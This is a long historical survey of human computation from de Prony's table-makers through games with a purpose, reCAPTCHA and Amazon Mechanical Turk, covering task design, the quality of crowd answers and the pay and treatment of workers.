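# The rise and ambitions of human computation research, 2003 to 2026

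## What human computation is and where the idea came from

Human computation uses people to carry out the steps of a computation that machines do badly or cannot do. For example, a program may send a person a photograph to check whether it shows a dog, or a smudged word from a scanned book to identify, and then use the answer in its next step. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the term its modern sense in his 2005 doctoral thesis. Quinn and Bederson's survey *Human Computation* (2011) quotes his definition of it as a way of "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve".

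The field's boundary moves because its definition covers what computers cannot yet do. Once software can read smudged print, that task drops out of the field, and researchers have to look for other steps that still need a person. Quinn and Bederson accept this, since they describe the field's problems as ones that computers might someday solve. In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, a review of twelve years of the field's conference, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) observed that generative AI can now complete many of the tasks that researchers used to send to crowds.

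### The basic terms

In their book *Human Computation* (2011), Law and von Ahn define computation as the process of turning an input into an output by following an explicit, finite set of instructions. Human computation is the same process carried out by people. Someone who multiplies two numbers is computing, and so is someone who tags a photograph.

On this view, human computation depends on who directs the work. Quinn and Bederson exclude Wikipedia because its volunteers choose which articles to write. They also exclude Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, because people made those links for their own reasons and not at a system's request. Law and von Ahn exclude projects such as SETI@home, whose participants lend their home computers' idle processors but contribute no thinking. They identify human computation by explicit control, which they grant comes in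 degrees. The designer decides which operations the job needs, who does each one, and how to get people to do it truthfully and well.

Crowdsourcing means giving work to a large group of people through an open call, usually over the internet. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word in *Wired* magazine in 2006 to describe work that an employee would otherwise have done. Quinn and Bederson build on this to distinguish the two ideas: human computation uses people in place of a computer, while crowdsourcing uses members of the public in place of regular workers. The two overlap when either a machine or a professional could do the job. Their example is translation, which software does quickly and cheaply and professionals do well, while a crowd of amateurs with some software support falls between the two. A firm that hires ten people on ordinary contracts to read the words its scanner missed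 is doing human computation without crowdsourcing. A firm that invites the public to design its logo is crowdsourcing but not doing human computation, because no computation directs the designers.

Most of the systems in this history ran on crowd work, which *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) defines as online tasks that distributed workers do for pay. The requester is the person, organisation or program that posts the tasks and pays for them. A microtask is a small self-contained piece of work that takes seconds or minutes, such as labelling one picture. Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk called its unit of paid work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Typical HITs paid a few cents each for labelling data, transcribing audio or answering surveys, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Task decomposition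 means splitting a large task into smaller ones that different people can do separately. A workflow is a fixed plan that sets which small tasks people do, in what order, and how the results are combined.

Redundancy means giving the same task to several people and combining their answers to reduce error. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, independently of one another, a program that takes the majority answer is right 97.2 per cent of the time. That is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.9³ = 0.729) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243). With five workers, the figure rises to about 99.1 per cent. The gain depends on independence. If the errors come from one photograph in ten that fools everybody, three workers do no better than one and cost three times as much.

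### Rooms full of computers

"Computer" was a job title for a long time. Law and von Ahn trace human computation back to the people who held that title and to the projects that organised dozens or hundreds of them.

The best-known early case began in France in the 1790s, when the government asked Gaspard de Prony, director of the national land survey, to produce trigonometric tables for its new decimal division of the right angle. He saw that he would not live to finish the tables using existing methods. As he recalled in 1824, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he then came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the passage on the division of labour in pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins.

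He formed three sections. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting values. Seventy or eighty others, who needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, did the remaining calculations.

The method of differences made this possible. In the sequence of squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the gaps are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Somebody who knows only the last square (16), the last gap (7) and the constant 2 can continue the table indefinitely without knowing that the numbers are squares. The next gap is 7 + 2 = 9, the next number is 16 + 9 = 25, and repeating these two additions gives the rest. Logarithms and sines have no such constant, but polynomials follow them very closely over short stretches, and the method works for polynomials. So the second section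 filled in the top line of each sheet, and the third section filled in the other ninety-nine by addition and subtraction, at 900 to 1,000 operations per person per day. De Prony estimated that at most one per cent of the roughly 2.3 million numbers came from formulas.

De Prony's workers did every calculation twice, a simple form of redundancy. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with, in his view, the most limited intelligence. History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers* repeats the popular story that these workers were hairdressers who had lost their jobs because of the Revolution. De Prony's address describes them only as people from very different worlds, many of whom had come for political shelter.

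The work was messier than later accounts suggest. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the manuscripts and dates the work from 1793 to about the middle of 1796, longer than the "less than two years" de Prony remembered. Nobody ever printed the full tables. Writing instructions that strangers could follow without judgment was also harder than it looked, even for addition and subtraction. Roegel argues that the plan seems to have left a great deal unspecified, and that de Prony and his colleagues probably understood this too late.

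The American counterpart was the Mathematical Tables Project, a Depression-era relief scheme that began in 1938. According to Law and von Ahn, it employed more than 450 people with no training in mathematics. Many of them only added and were not allowed even to subtract, if Stern's reader review correctly describes *When Computers Were Human*, by the historian David Grier. Notes on a talk by Grier, *David Grier, Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing* (2010), say that the project shrank to 120 people when labour became more expensive, and by 1946 to 60 with specific skills, and reportedly stayed just as efficient. This claim is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the pin factory example and raises the question of whether many people doing fragments of the work can match a few who understand it.

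Electronic machines then took over the sums, but not the work of seeing or understanding language. By around 2000, the web offered a way to reach people who could do both. The Open Mind Initiative asked volunteers on the internet to answer questions and teach concepts, and fed their contributions to machine-learning programs. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish describe the project as related to their ESP game, in which players label pictures. But they did not expect volunteers to label every image on the web out of goodwill, so they set out to make the labelling fun.

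### Ten thousand photographs, four ways

Suppose that an archive in 2005 holds 10,000 photographs without captions and wants the public to be able to search them. No software of the time can describe them well enough. (The prices below are invented, but of a realistic size.)

The archive could build a game like that of von Ahn and Dabbish. A program pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same photograph, and neither can see what the other types. They score when they type the same word, which becomes a label. Since the photograph is all they have in common, the easiest way to match is to name something in it. Matching also helps keep the labels accurate, because two people who cannot confer will seldom type the same irrelevant word. The players are unpaid and play for fun. The next pair to see that photograph may not use the same word, which pushes them towards something more specific.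 If every pair labelled 15 photographs in a round of two and a half minutes, labelling all 10,000 once would take 667 rounds, or about 56 person-hours. The archive would get only individual words such as "dog" and "lake", though, rather than sentences.

The archive could instead pay for descriptions. As requester, it posts each photograph as a microtask, and the worker sees the picture, a line of instructions and a box to type in. At five cents a description, three descriptions of every photograph cost $1,500 plus the marketplace's fee. Quinn and Bederson cite an analysis in which about 90 per cent of tasks on Mechanical Turk paid ten cents or less, so five cents would not have been unusual. They also point out that money gives people a reason to cheat. For a question with fixed answers, such as whether the picture shows a person, the archive can take a majority vote and mix in photographs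 whose answers it already knows, to catch workers who click at random. But three honest workers asked for a description will write three different sentences, and Kittur and colleagues note that both checks may be unavailable when the task is to write something.

A workflow avoids this problem by making the check a separate task. One worker writes a description. A second sees the photograph and the description, and improves the description. Three more see the photograph with both versions and vote for the better one, which goes to the next improver. The workers still work for the money, but each now sees only one step. At five cents for each piece of writing and one cent for each vote, a first draft and two rounds of improvement cost 21 cents a photograph, or $2,100 in all. Quinn and Bederson describe a test of a similar loop on Mechanical Turk, in which workers deciphered badly distorted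 text. Passing the work along could give very good results, but the quality was less consistent than with the method the experimenters compared it to.

The archive could also split the job much further. One worker lists the objects in the picture, another names the setting, a third notes what the people are doing, and a fourth, who never sees the photograph, combines their answers into a sentence. Each task is very easy, but "man, boy, lake, arms raised" fits a swimming lesson and a drowning equally well. The fourth worker can't tell which it is, so the description can be wrong even when the other three answers are correct.

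In a prize contest, the archive publishes the whole collection instead of splitting it up, and offers, say, $5,000 for the best complete set of descriptions. This is called broadcast search. Many outsiders see the entire problem, and only the best solution wins the prize. The entrants might include a retired picture editor or a student with a clever program, and they compete for the money or the reputation. The archive checks each entry against a few hundred descriptions that its own staff wrote and withheld. Kittur and colleagues place contests at the massively redundant end of the range of workflows, which seems right, though the losers do the redundant work without pay. By Quinn and Bederson's test, a contest is probably crowdsourcing but not human computation, because the entrants decide for themselves how to do the work.

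The fourth worker's problem is also the central worry about factored cognition, the proposal that many people or AI models can think through a hard problem together even though each sees only a small part of it. Supporters study human computation because its researchers built working systems of this kind, with strangers doing the parts. Critics study the same systems to find the kinds of work that researchers failed to divide, or divided but failed to recombine.

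### Main events, 2003 to 2026

- **2003:** Von Ahn and Dabbish put the ESP game online on 9 August.
- **2005:** Von Ahn completes his thesis. Amazon launches Mechanical Turk under the slogan "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* recalls.
- **2006:** Howe coins "crowdsourcing".
- **2009:** Researchers hold the first Workshop on Human Computation, in Paris.
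- **2010:** Two research teams present software that calls on paid workers while it runs: VizWiz, which answers blind people's questions about their photographs, and Soylent, a word processor.
- **2013:** Kittur and colleagues publish their agenda for complex crowd work. The Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing (HCOMP) begins.
- **2018:** Researchers report worsening crowd data and answers that look automated. Amazon tries to reposition Mechanical Turk as a source of training data for AI.
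- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2026:** Amazon closes Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July and, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), to everyone on 30 September.

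## Games with a purpose and reCAPTCHA, 2003 to 2011

A game with a purpose produces useful data as a by-product of play. Von Ahn and Dabbish built the best-known one, the ESP game, to label most of the images on the web. Image search at the time relied on the text around a picture, which could be badly misleading. When they searched Google's images for "car", the top result was a map of Chicago. They also wanted to use the labels to train computer vision programs and to have software read them aloud to blind people.

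### How the ESP game worked

In the ESP Game, two strangers saw the same picture and tried to type the same word for it. They were told only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture.

The server started new games every 30 seconds and paired the waiting players at random, so two friends who logged in together would probably not be paired. Partners matched if both typed the same word while the image was on the screen, even if they typed it at different times. They could skip an image only if both asked to pass.

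Words that earlier pairs had matched on were taboo for that image. The game showed up to six of them beside the picture, and players also couldn't use their plurals or any phrase containing them. If the first pair to see a photograph agreed on "dog", the next pair had to agree on a different word, perhaps "leash", and a later pair might agree on "canine". When pairs kept passing on an image, the server could remove it from play for some months.

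The label threshold is the number of pairs of players who must agree on a word before it counts as a label. Von Ahn and Dabbish set it at one, though a designer who wanted very reliable labels could set it at 40.

In the early days, often only one person was playing. The server then replayed someone's guesses from an earlier game, with the original timing, as if they came from a live partner. A match on the word that the earlier pair had agreed on confirmed the old label, and a match on any other word added a new one.

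These recordings also helped against cheating. If a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every image, pairs would start agreeing much faster than usual. The server could easily detect this and switch most players to recorded partners, who had made their guesses before the plan existed. The server also refused to pair two players with the same internet address, since they might be one person. Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested banning a word for the rest of a pair's session once they had matched on it, and requiring more than one pair to agree on a label before accepting it. A group could get round the ban by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on, but a false label would then be accepted only if the same image came up in the same position in several of their games.

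### The first four months

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80 per cent of the players came back on another day, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each.

Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels in three ways. They searched the collection for ten randomly chosen labels, including "dog", "stamp" and "Witherspoon", and every image returned fit the label. They asked 15 people to write six words describing each of 20 images, and for every image, those words included at least five of the game's six labels. They showed another 15 people 20 images with the first six labels for each. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and that 0.1 of the labels had nothing to do with the image.

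These results are good, but the samples were small and probably made the game look slightly better than it was. The 20 test images came from the only 1,023 that had more than five labels at the time. With 15 people writing six words each, an image could receive up to 90 words, so an ordinary label had many chances to appear. The tests establish that players typed words that fitted the picture, although nobody had told them to, but not that the words were informative.

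The paper's main forecast was that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label every image in Google's index in 31 days. A pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute, so 2,500 pairs would produce 9,725 a minute, or about 14 million a day. At that rate, 425 million images would get one label each in a little over 30 days. Von Ahn and Dabbish thought 5,000 players perfectly reasonable for a game on a popular site, since they had found 107,000 people on Yahoo! Games one weekday afternoon.

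The game actually collected about 10,300 labels a day, a rate at which the same job would take about 113 years. At 3.89 labels a minute, that means fewer than four people were playing at any one time, on average. So the forecast relied on a sound measurement of how fast people label and an untested assumption about how many would keep playing. By July 2008, some 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels, or roughly 28,000 a day over the five years. Even at that rate, it would take about 42 years to give one label to each image that Google had indexed in 2003.

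The designers later proposed measuring a game by its expected contribution per player, which accounts for how long people keep playing. It is throughput, the average number of problems solved per hour of human play, multiplied by average lifetime play, the total time the average player spends on the game. For the ESP game, the designers put throughput at 233 labels per human-hour and average lifetime play at 91 minutes, which gives about 353 labels per player.

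The 233 looks like a mistake, however. It is 3.89 × 60, the hourly output of a pair, so the figure per person should be about half that, and the expected contribution about 177 labels. At that rate, giving each of the 425 million images one label would take about 2.4 million players. The measure also leaves out how many people will ever try the game, as its designers acknowledged.

### Labels that a program could guess

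Google put its own version of the game, Image Labeler, online in 2006. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, described a program that played it with human partners without looking at the pictures. All it used was the list of taboo words. For each word *t* that it might type, given the set *T* of taboo words on the screen, it estimated

P(*t* | *T*) ∝ P(*t*) × ∏ P(*s* | *t*), with the product running over every taboo word *s* in *T*.

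Here P(*t*) is the word's share of all labels in the training data, and P(*s* | *t*) is the share of images labelled *t* that already had the label *s*. The program smoothed these estimates to avoid zeros. Multiplying them treats the taboo words as independent given *t*, which is not true, but the approximation was good enough. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

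The program agreed with its partner on 69 per cent of 1,335 images over 205 games. It agreed on 81 per cent of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word, which implies that it agreed on only about one in nine of the other 230. The program relied almost entirely on the taboo words, which were meant to draw out more specific labels.

The 81 per cent figure overstates how predictable any single label was. The program typed about four words per image, its partner could type several, and only 17 per cent of the program's words matched. Robertson and colleagues also measured information in bits, where a label with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If all 4,958 words in their data were equally likely, each label would carry 12.3 bits. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth carried 7.5, about as much as a choice among 180 equally likely words.

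The individual words may be a more serious problem. Of the images labelled "guy", 81 per cent also had the label "man". Colours made up over 10 per cent of the taboo words. These labels were correct, but a search engine that already finds 150 million results for "car" gains little from another picture of a car. The scoring encourages such labels. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is far more likely to type "tree" or "green".

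*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (Jain and Parkes, 2008) models this as a game in which each player chooses how hard to think about the picture and in what order to type the words that come to mind. A player who makes little effort draws only from the most common words for that picture, while one who makes a great deal of effort draws from all of them. If both players care only about matching as early as possible, making little effort and typing the most common words first is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better on average by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Against a partner who starts with common words, "tree" offers the best chance of an early match, so the extra effort of thinking of "oak" doesn't help. The result holds for any distribution of word frequencies, even when the model attaches no penalty to effort.

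The model leaves out taboo words, the one device in the game meant to stop players from settling on easy words. It also doesn't show that the lazy way of playing is the only stable one. Jain and Parkes (2009), in *The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems*, took the picture-blind program as fairly strong evidence that real players do settle on easy words. They also pointed out that the equilibrium depends on what players want. If players care first about matching on rare words and only then about speed, high effort can be an equilibrium too.

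A designer could try to produce such preferences through the score. Robertson and colleagues suggested awarding points in proportion to the information in a label, or making an obvious word such as "black" count only after ten seconds. They also suggested hiding the taboo words and showing only their number. Google already awarded between 50 and 150 points according to how specific a label was, but Robertson and colleagues found the points only weakly related to how rare the words were.

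None of this shows that the same people would have labelled better without a game. Huang and Fu (2012) tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*. They recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 0 to 5, how close in meaning the two sentences in each of 20 pairs were. Thirty used a plain form, and another thirty played a game with points, a leaderboard and an apparent partner, whose answers had come from an earlier worker. The remaining ninety used versions with only some of these features.

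The full game produced good labels 68 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for the plain form. Eleven of its thirty players said they would love to do the task again unpaid, compared with two of the thirty who used the form. The points and leaderboard seem to have improved the answers, while the apparent partner did more to make people willing to return. These results are evidence in favour of games, but the task had accepted answers for players to converge on. Huang and Fu doubted that the mechanism would work as well for labelling images, where the right answer is less clear.

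### Turning other tasks into games

The designers sorted their games into three templates. The ESP game is an output-agreement game, in which both players get the same input and must produce the same output.

In an inversion-problem game, one player describes something and the other guesses what it is. *Peekaboom*, by von Ahn, Liu and Blum, used this format to locate objects in pictures. A player called Boom sees a picture and a word, and uncovers parts of the picture for a player called Peek, who tries to guess the word. *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006) explained that if the picture contains a car and a dog and the word is "dog", Boom does best to uncover only the dog. Combining the results of many such games shows which area of the picture belongs to the word.

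Verbosity used the same template to collect common-sense facts. The describer got a word such as "milk" and completed sentence openings like "it looks like" or "it is a type of" for the guesser. *Playing GWAP With Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2009) reports that there were six of these openings. A false or useless description made the word harder to guess, so the describer had a reason to be accurate.

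Edith Law and von Ahn developed input agreement after their first version of TagATune, a game for labelling sounds, failed. That version followed the design of the ESP Game, so both players heard the same clip and tried to type the same description. *Input-Agreement* (2009) reports that players gave up on 36 per cent of the clips. One would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", which mean the same but do not match. The only good strategy players found was to be as vague as possible.

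The redesign borrowed from a psychology experiment in which pairs of people drew what they heard and guessed from the drawings whether they had heard the same piano music. In the new TagATune, each player heard a clip, typed descriptions that the other could read, and decided whether the two clips were the same. They scored only if both were right. Players could be specific because they no longer had to enter the same word, and the game did not need to stop them from conferring because it already let them communicate. Players now passed on 0.5 per cent of rounds. In seven months, 14,224 people labelled 30,237 clips and produced 108,558 tags that at least two players had entered.

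The tags were useful but messier than those from the ESP game. Law and von Ahn asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge the tags for 20 music clips, and kept the answers of the 80 who had spent long enough to listen to the clips. Of the tags that two or more players had entered, these workers said they would use 78 per cent to describe the music and that 17 per cent had nothing to do with it. Many of the irrelevant tags were conversation, such as "same", "diff" and "yes", which a program could filter out fairly easily.

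TagATune shows how much depended on finding the right game for each task. Its first and second versions both asked for descriptions of sounds, but only one of them frustrated people. A designer could also go wrong by simply attaching a task to a game. *Validating and Extending Semantic Knowledge Bases* (2014) gives the example of a game about raising a pet, in which players had to answer common-sense questions to earn pet food. The questions were a chore that kept players from the game, so they had less reason to answer carefully. Jain and Parkes listed as an open problem whether any formal model could predict how much fun a mental task would be. Without such a model, designers had to invent a new game for each task and could find out only afterwards whether people would play it.

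### reCAPTCHA

Von Ahn's other large system, reCAPTCHA, did not depend on fun. It used the effort people put into solving CAPTCHAs to read words that software could not make out in old books and newspapers. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, usually some distorted letters, that a website shows visitors to keep out automated programs. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, estimated that people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day.

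In reCAPTCHA, two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or produced something that was not in the dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious and sent it to people. A website visitor saw the suspicious word and a control word, whose answer the system already knew, both distorted and in random order. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system treated them as human and recorded their answer for the suspicious word as a plausible reading.

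Each person's reading counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a reading needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two matching human readings were therefore enough if one program's reading also matched. If both programs had misread the word, three people had to agree, and the word could then serve as a control word for other visitors. About 68 per cent of the words needed only two people. After six people had asked for a different pair of words, the system rejected the word as unreadable.

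Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 *New York Times* articles from 1860 to 1970, containing 24,080 words. It got 99.1 per cent of the words right, while a recognition program alone got 83.5 per cent. The professional transcripts they used as the standard had contained 189 errors before correction, not many fewer than reCAPTCHA's 216.

This result was surprisingly good, given that people saw each word without its surrounding sentence. Most printed words can be read on their own, and each reading has an obvious place on the page. The most common errors came from the software that split the page into words and aligned the results, which sometimes missed a word altogether.

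In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of its puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words. By then the system was handling more than 4 million words a day, nearly 400 times the number of labels that the ESP game had collected daily in its first months. Words and labels are different products, but the comparison gives an idea of how much it helped that people already had to solve a puzzle to open an email account or buy a ticket. In a test, users took 13.1 seconds on average to solve the two-word puzzle, compared with 13.5 for an ordinary CAPTCHA. Users also tended to complain less about reCAPTCHA than they had about other CAPTCHAs, which von Ahn and colleagues attributed partly to people liking the cause.

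### Skilled players, and what became of the projects

Foldit, which researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, gave players a harder task than recognizing a dog or reading a smudged word, which almost anyone can do in seconds. Players compete to find the best structure for a protein, a long molecule that folds into a particular shape. They pull and twist a three-dimensional model of the molecule, and their score changes with the estimated energy of its shape. In 2011, players modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for researchers to work out its structure, after other methods had failed for years.

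Foldit's players see the whole protein and have time to learn. Their score comes from an estimate of the physics, so an idea that nobody else has had can win, whereas the ESP game rewards only answers that match a partner's. Foldit is therefore good evidence that unpaid players can do difficult work, but poor evidence that such work can be divided among people who see only their own part. It also needed one of the few problems for which a program can score an answer without knowing the solution.

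Google announced the end of Image Labeler on 2 September 2011, in a list of ten products it was closing or merging. Google's *A fall spring-clean* (2011) gives no specific reason, beyond the general remark that some bets pay off and others don't. By then, researchers had used paid workers instead of players to build ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. The site gwap.com, where von Ahn's group had offered the ESP game, TagATune, Verbosity and others, has closed too. ReCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009, lasted longer.

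Von Ahn's next project, Duolingo, offered people language lessons in return for their work. He founded it with Severin Hacker, who had worked with him on the games, and it opened to the public in 2012 as a free course. Under the original plan, learners would translate real text from the web as practice. The software would combine several learners' versions of each sentence, and the company would sell the translations to pay for the lessons. CNN and BuzzFeed signed up as customers in 2013. Duolingo later dropped the translation business and turned to subscriptions, advertising and a paid English test.

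## Mechanical Turk and the idea of people as a software service, 2005 to 2012

Requesters on Mechanical Turk could post any task that fitted into a web form and set its price, whereas makers of games with a purpose needed a new game for each kind of task.

### Where the platform came from

Amazon had millions of product pages and wanted to remove the duplicates. Software could find only some of them, so the company built a website where people earned a few cents for each duplicate they correctly identified. Jason Pontin described this in the *New York Times* in March 2007, in an article that Chess Daily News reposted as *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans*.

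Amazon had already described a more general system in a patent by Harinarayan and colleagues, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*. Amazon filed the original application in October 2001, almost two years before the ESP game went online. In the patent, a server splits a task into subtasks that anybody can do without training, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person, and sends them to people at their own computers. The program requesting the work specifies the required accuracy, the cost and the time allowed. The system can take the most common answer, require a minimum number of people to agree, or give more weight to answers from people with a good record. It also rates the combined power of the available people, much as engineers rate a processor by its clock speed.

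The patent describes the splitting in less detail. An operator does it by hand, or a program does it by preset rules. The patent's example, an archive of articles divided by date, is a very easy case.

Mechanical Turk opened on 2 November 2005. *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (AWS, 2005) presented it as reversing the usual roles, so that a program asks a person to do something and waits for the result. The name comes from a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which had a human player hidden inside. The phrase "artificial artificial intelligence" is the same joke, since people supply the answers that seem to come from an artificial intelligence in the software. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Pontin that "instead of calling a computer service to perform the function, it calls a human". At MIT in 2006, he called the product "human-as-a-service".

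Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon explained the company's reasoning in a 2006 article for ACM Queue. Besides the catalogue, Amazon needed people to tell whether scanned Japanese text ran across or down the page, and to choose the best street photograph of each business in a directory. There could be millions of items to process one day and an entirely different kind of work the next, so adjusting the number of staff was impractical. Each item needed "little, if any, global context". Amazon therefore designed the platform around work that was already easy to divide.

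### One HIT from posting to payment

Suppose a requester offers five workers five cents each to say whether a picture shows a dog, an example from the ACM Queue article. The requester first deposits 27.5 cents, which covers 25 cents for the workers and Amazon's original 10 per cent fee. Amazon asked for the money in advance to protect workers from requesters who did not intend to pay.

The requester's program then sends Mechanical Turk the picture, the question, the price, the number of answers needed and any qualifications workers must have. A qualification can be a test, for example in reading French, or a minimum approval rate, which is the percentage of a worker's past tasks that requesters have approved. Mechanical Turk returns an identifier for the HIT and lists the HIT on the site.

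A worker who meets the requirements finds the HIT in the list, accepts it, looks at the picture, chooses an answer and submits it. The site never gives the same HIT to the same worker twice, so the five answers come from five different workers.

Meanwhile, the requester's program keeps checking whether all five answers have arrived. When they have, it collects and compares them. If four workers answered yes and one answered no, it records a yes. The requester has up to 30 days to approve all five answers, which releases the payments, or to reject the one that disagrees. A rejected answer earns the worker nothing and lowers their approval rate.

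### How the design made workers interchangeable

Barr and Cabrera compared using Mechanical Turk to making a remote procedure call, in which a program has another computer run a function and return the result. The programmer doesn't need to know which machine did the work or, in Mechanical Turk's case, which person.

Several features of Mechanical Turk made it possible to treat people as a software service. IEEE Spectrum noted that workers appeared as numbers rather than names. Requesters chose workers by setting filters instead of interviewing them, so they could hire thousands within hours. Requesters set the price, which workers could only accept or decline. Requesters alone decided whether an answer was good enough, and they could use answers they had refused to pay for.

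Workers could message a requester who rejected their work, but the requester didn't have to reply. Dahn Tamir, who posted tasks on a large scale, told Lilly Irani, a researcher who studied the platform, that reading an email took time worth more than the payment in dispute. Irani's *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor* also quotes the head of a crowdsourcing company who used complaints mainly to judge how well his software managed workers. If many people complained, his team might change the software, but they rarely reversed earlier rejections. Irani concluded that the system treated people as "fungible cognition", meaning that one worker's thinking could stand in for any other's.

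Amazon's terms later required requesters to have a good reason for rejecting work. The 2026 version of Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* includes this rule but also states that Amazon is not responsible for resolving disputes, so nobody on the site is obliged to consider a worker's complaint, even a valid one.

Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of the platform, argued that limited contact also protected workers from discrimination by race or gender. This is an advantage of hiring workers by ID number, although requesters could still exclude workers by country, and did.

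### The studies that drew researchers in

*Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* (2007), by Su, Pavlov and two colleagues at Yahoo, reports what they believed was the first public study of this way of collecting data. They call the platform "System M", but their description closely matches Mechanical Turk. They ran 11 experiments of 300 questions each, with 155 workers in total, and paid one cent per approved answer. Workers judged whether two hotel listings described the same business, or picked out the brand, model or intended age group from a product description.

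With three answers to each question and a qualification test for workers, the majority answer was right for up to 82 per cent of the hotel questions, 95 per cent of the age questions, 85 per cent of the brand questions and 80 per cent of the model questions. Three answers cost at most 4.5 cents, including commission. Without a test, 300 brand questions took 37 minutes. Testing usually improved accuracy but slowed the work because fewer people were eligible. With the strictest test, the age questions took more than 18 hours instead of 42 minutes.

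The results also show the limits of asking several workers the same question. In the hotel experiment with five answers per question, individual answers were right 73.5 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, at least three of the five workers would have been right on about 88 per cent of the questions. The actual figure was 75 per cent, so the extra answers added almost nothing. Some pairs of listings probably misled most of the people who saw them.

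This also affected pay, because Su and colleagues paid only the workers who agreed with the majority. Judging by the figures, the majority chose an answer that the reference data marked as wrong for about one hotel question in five. Those workers were still paid their cent, while anyone who gave the reference answer received nothing. The reference data also had errors, such as listing a shoe's brand as part of its model name when the workers had correctly left it out.

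Su and colleagues also posted their 81 test questions on Yahoo! Answers, where volunteers answered questions from the public. Nearly every question got a reply, but many replies were chatty, hard for a program to read, or wrong. But one volunteer phoned a hotel and learned that its two listings differed because the franchise had changed. About 8 per cent of the replies contained useful information that nobody had asked for, while none of the paid workers added anything to the brand and model answers they typed. The paid workers' answers were much easier to process, but a worker filling in a multiple-choice form can't report that a question has a more complicated answer.

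Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, tested the platform on a task that required judgment. They paid workers five cents to rate a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and suggest improvements, then compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In two days, 58 workers produced 210 ratings of 14 articles. The correlation with the administrators' ratings was 0.50, and 48.6 per cent of the written suggestions were uninformative, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted in for every article. Eight workers accounted for 73 per cent of the suspicious-looking responses.

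For a second experiment, Kittur and colleagues changed the task so that faking a believable answer would take about as much effort as answering honestly. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords. The share of invalid responses fell to 2.5 per cent, the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

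The drop in useless answers is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the change in question, since "none" could be an honest answer when workers were asked for improvements but not when they were asked for keywords. The better match with the administrators is weaker evidence, because a difference between 0.50 and 0.66 could easily arise by chance with only 14 articles. Still, the encouraging lesson for researchers was that bad data did not necessarily mean bad workers, and that a requester could fix much of it by redesigning the task. The first experiment had also cost at most $10.50 in wages, so researchers could afford this kind of trial and error.

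### Who the workers were and what they earned

In March 2007, Amazon claimed that Mechanical Turk had more than 100,000 workers in over 100 countries. Most of the early workers were American, but by 2010 the workforce was split largely between the United States and India, partly because Amazon had started paying Indian workers in rupees. Workers in most other countries could be paid only in Amazon credit. Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013) cites a survey that put the American share at 46.8 per cent. It also reports that a significant minority of workers relied on the money for household expenses, while others worked for fun or because they were bored, sometimes at another job.

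Estimates of pay varied, but nearly all were low. In the Yahoo experiments, average pay ranged from $0.78 to $3.06 an hour. Irani and Silberman estimated that experienced workers earned a few dollars an hour, and The Verge's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turkers want to be recognized as ‘actual human beings’* (2014) put pay at $2 to $3 an hour.

These figures differ partly because researchers must choose which time to count. Su and colleagues counted from when a worker accepted the first task in an experiment until the worker submitted the last. This included any breaks and time spent on other requesters' tasks, which made pay look lower, but left out the time spent finding the work and taking the unpaid qualification test, which made pay look higher. Their best-paid worker answered 236 questions in 21 minutes, or $6.53 an hour. If finding that batch of work had taken another 20 minutes, the rate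 would have been about $3.40.

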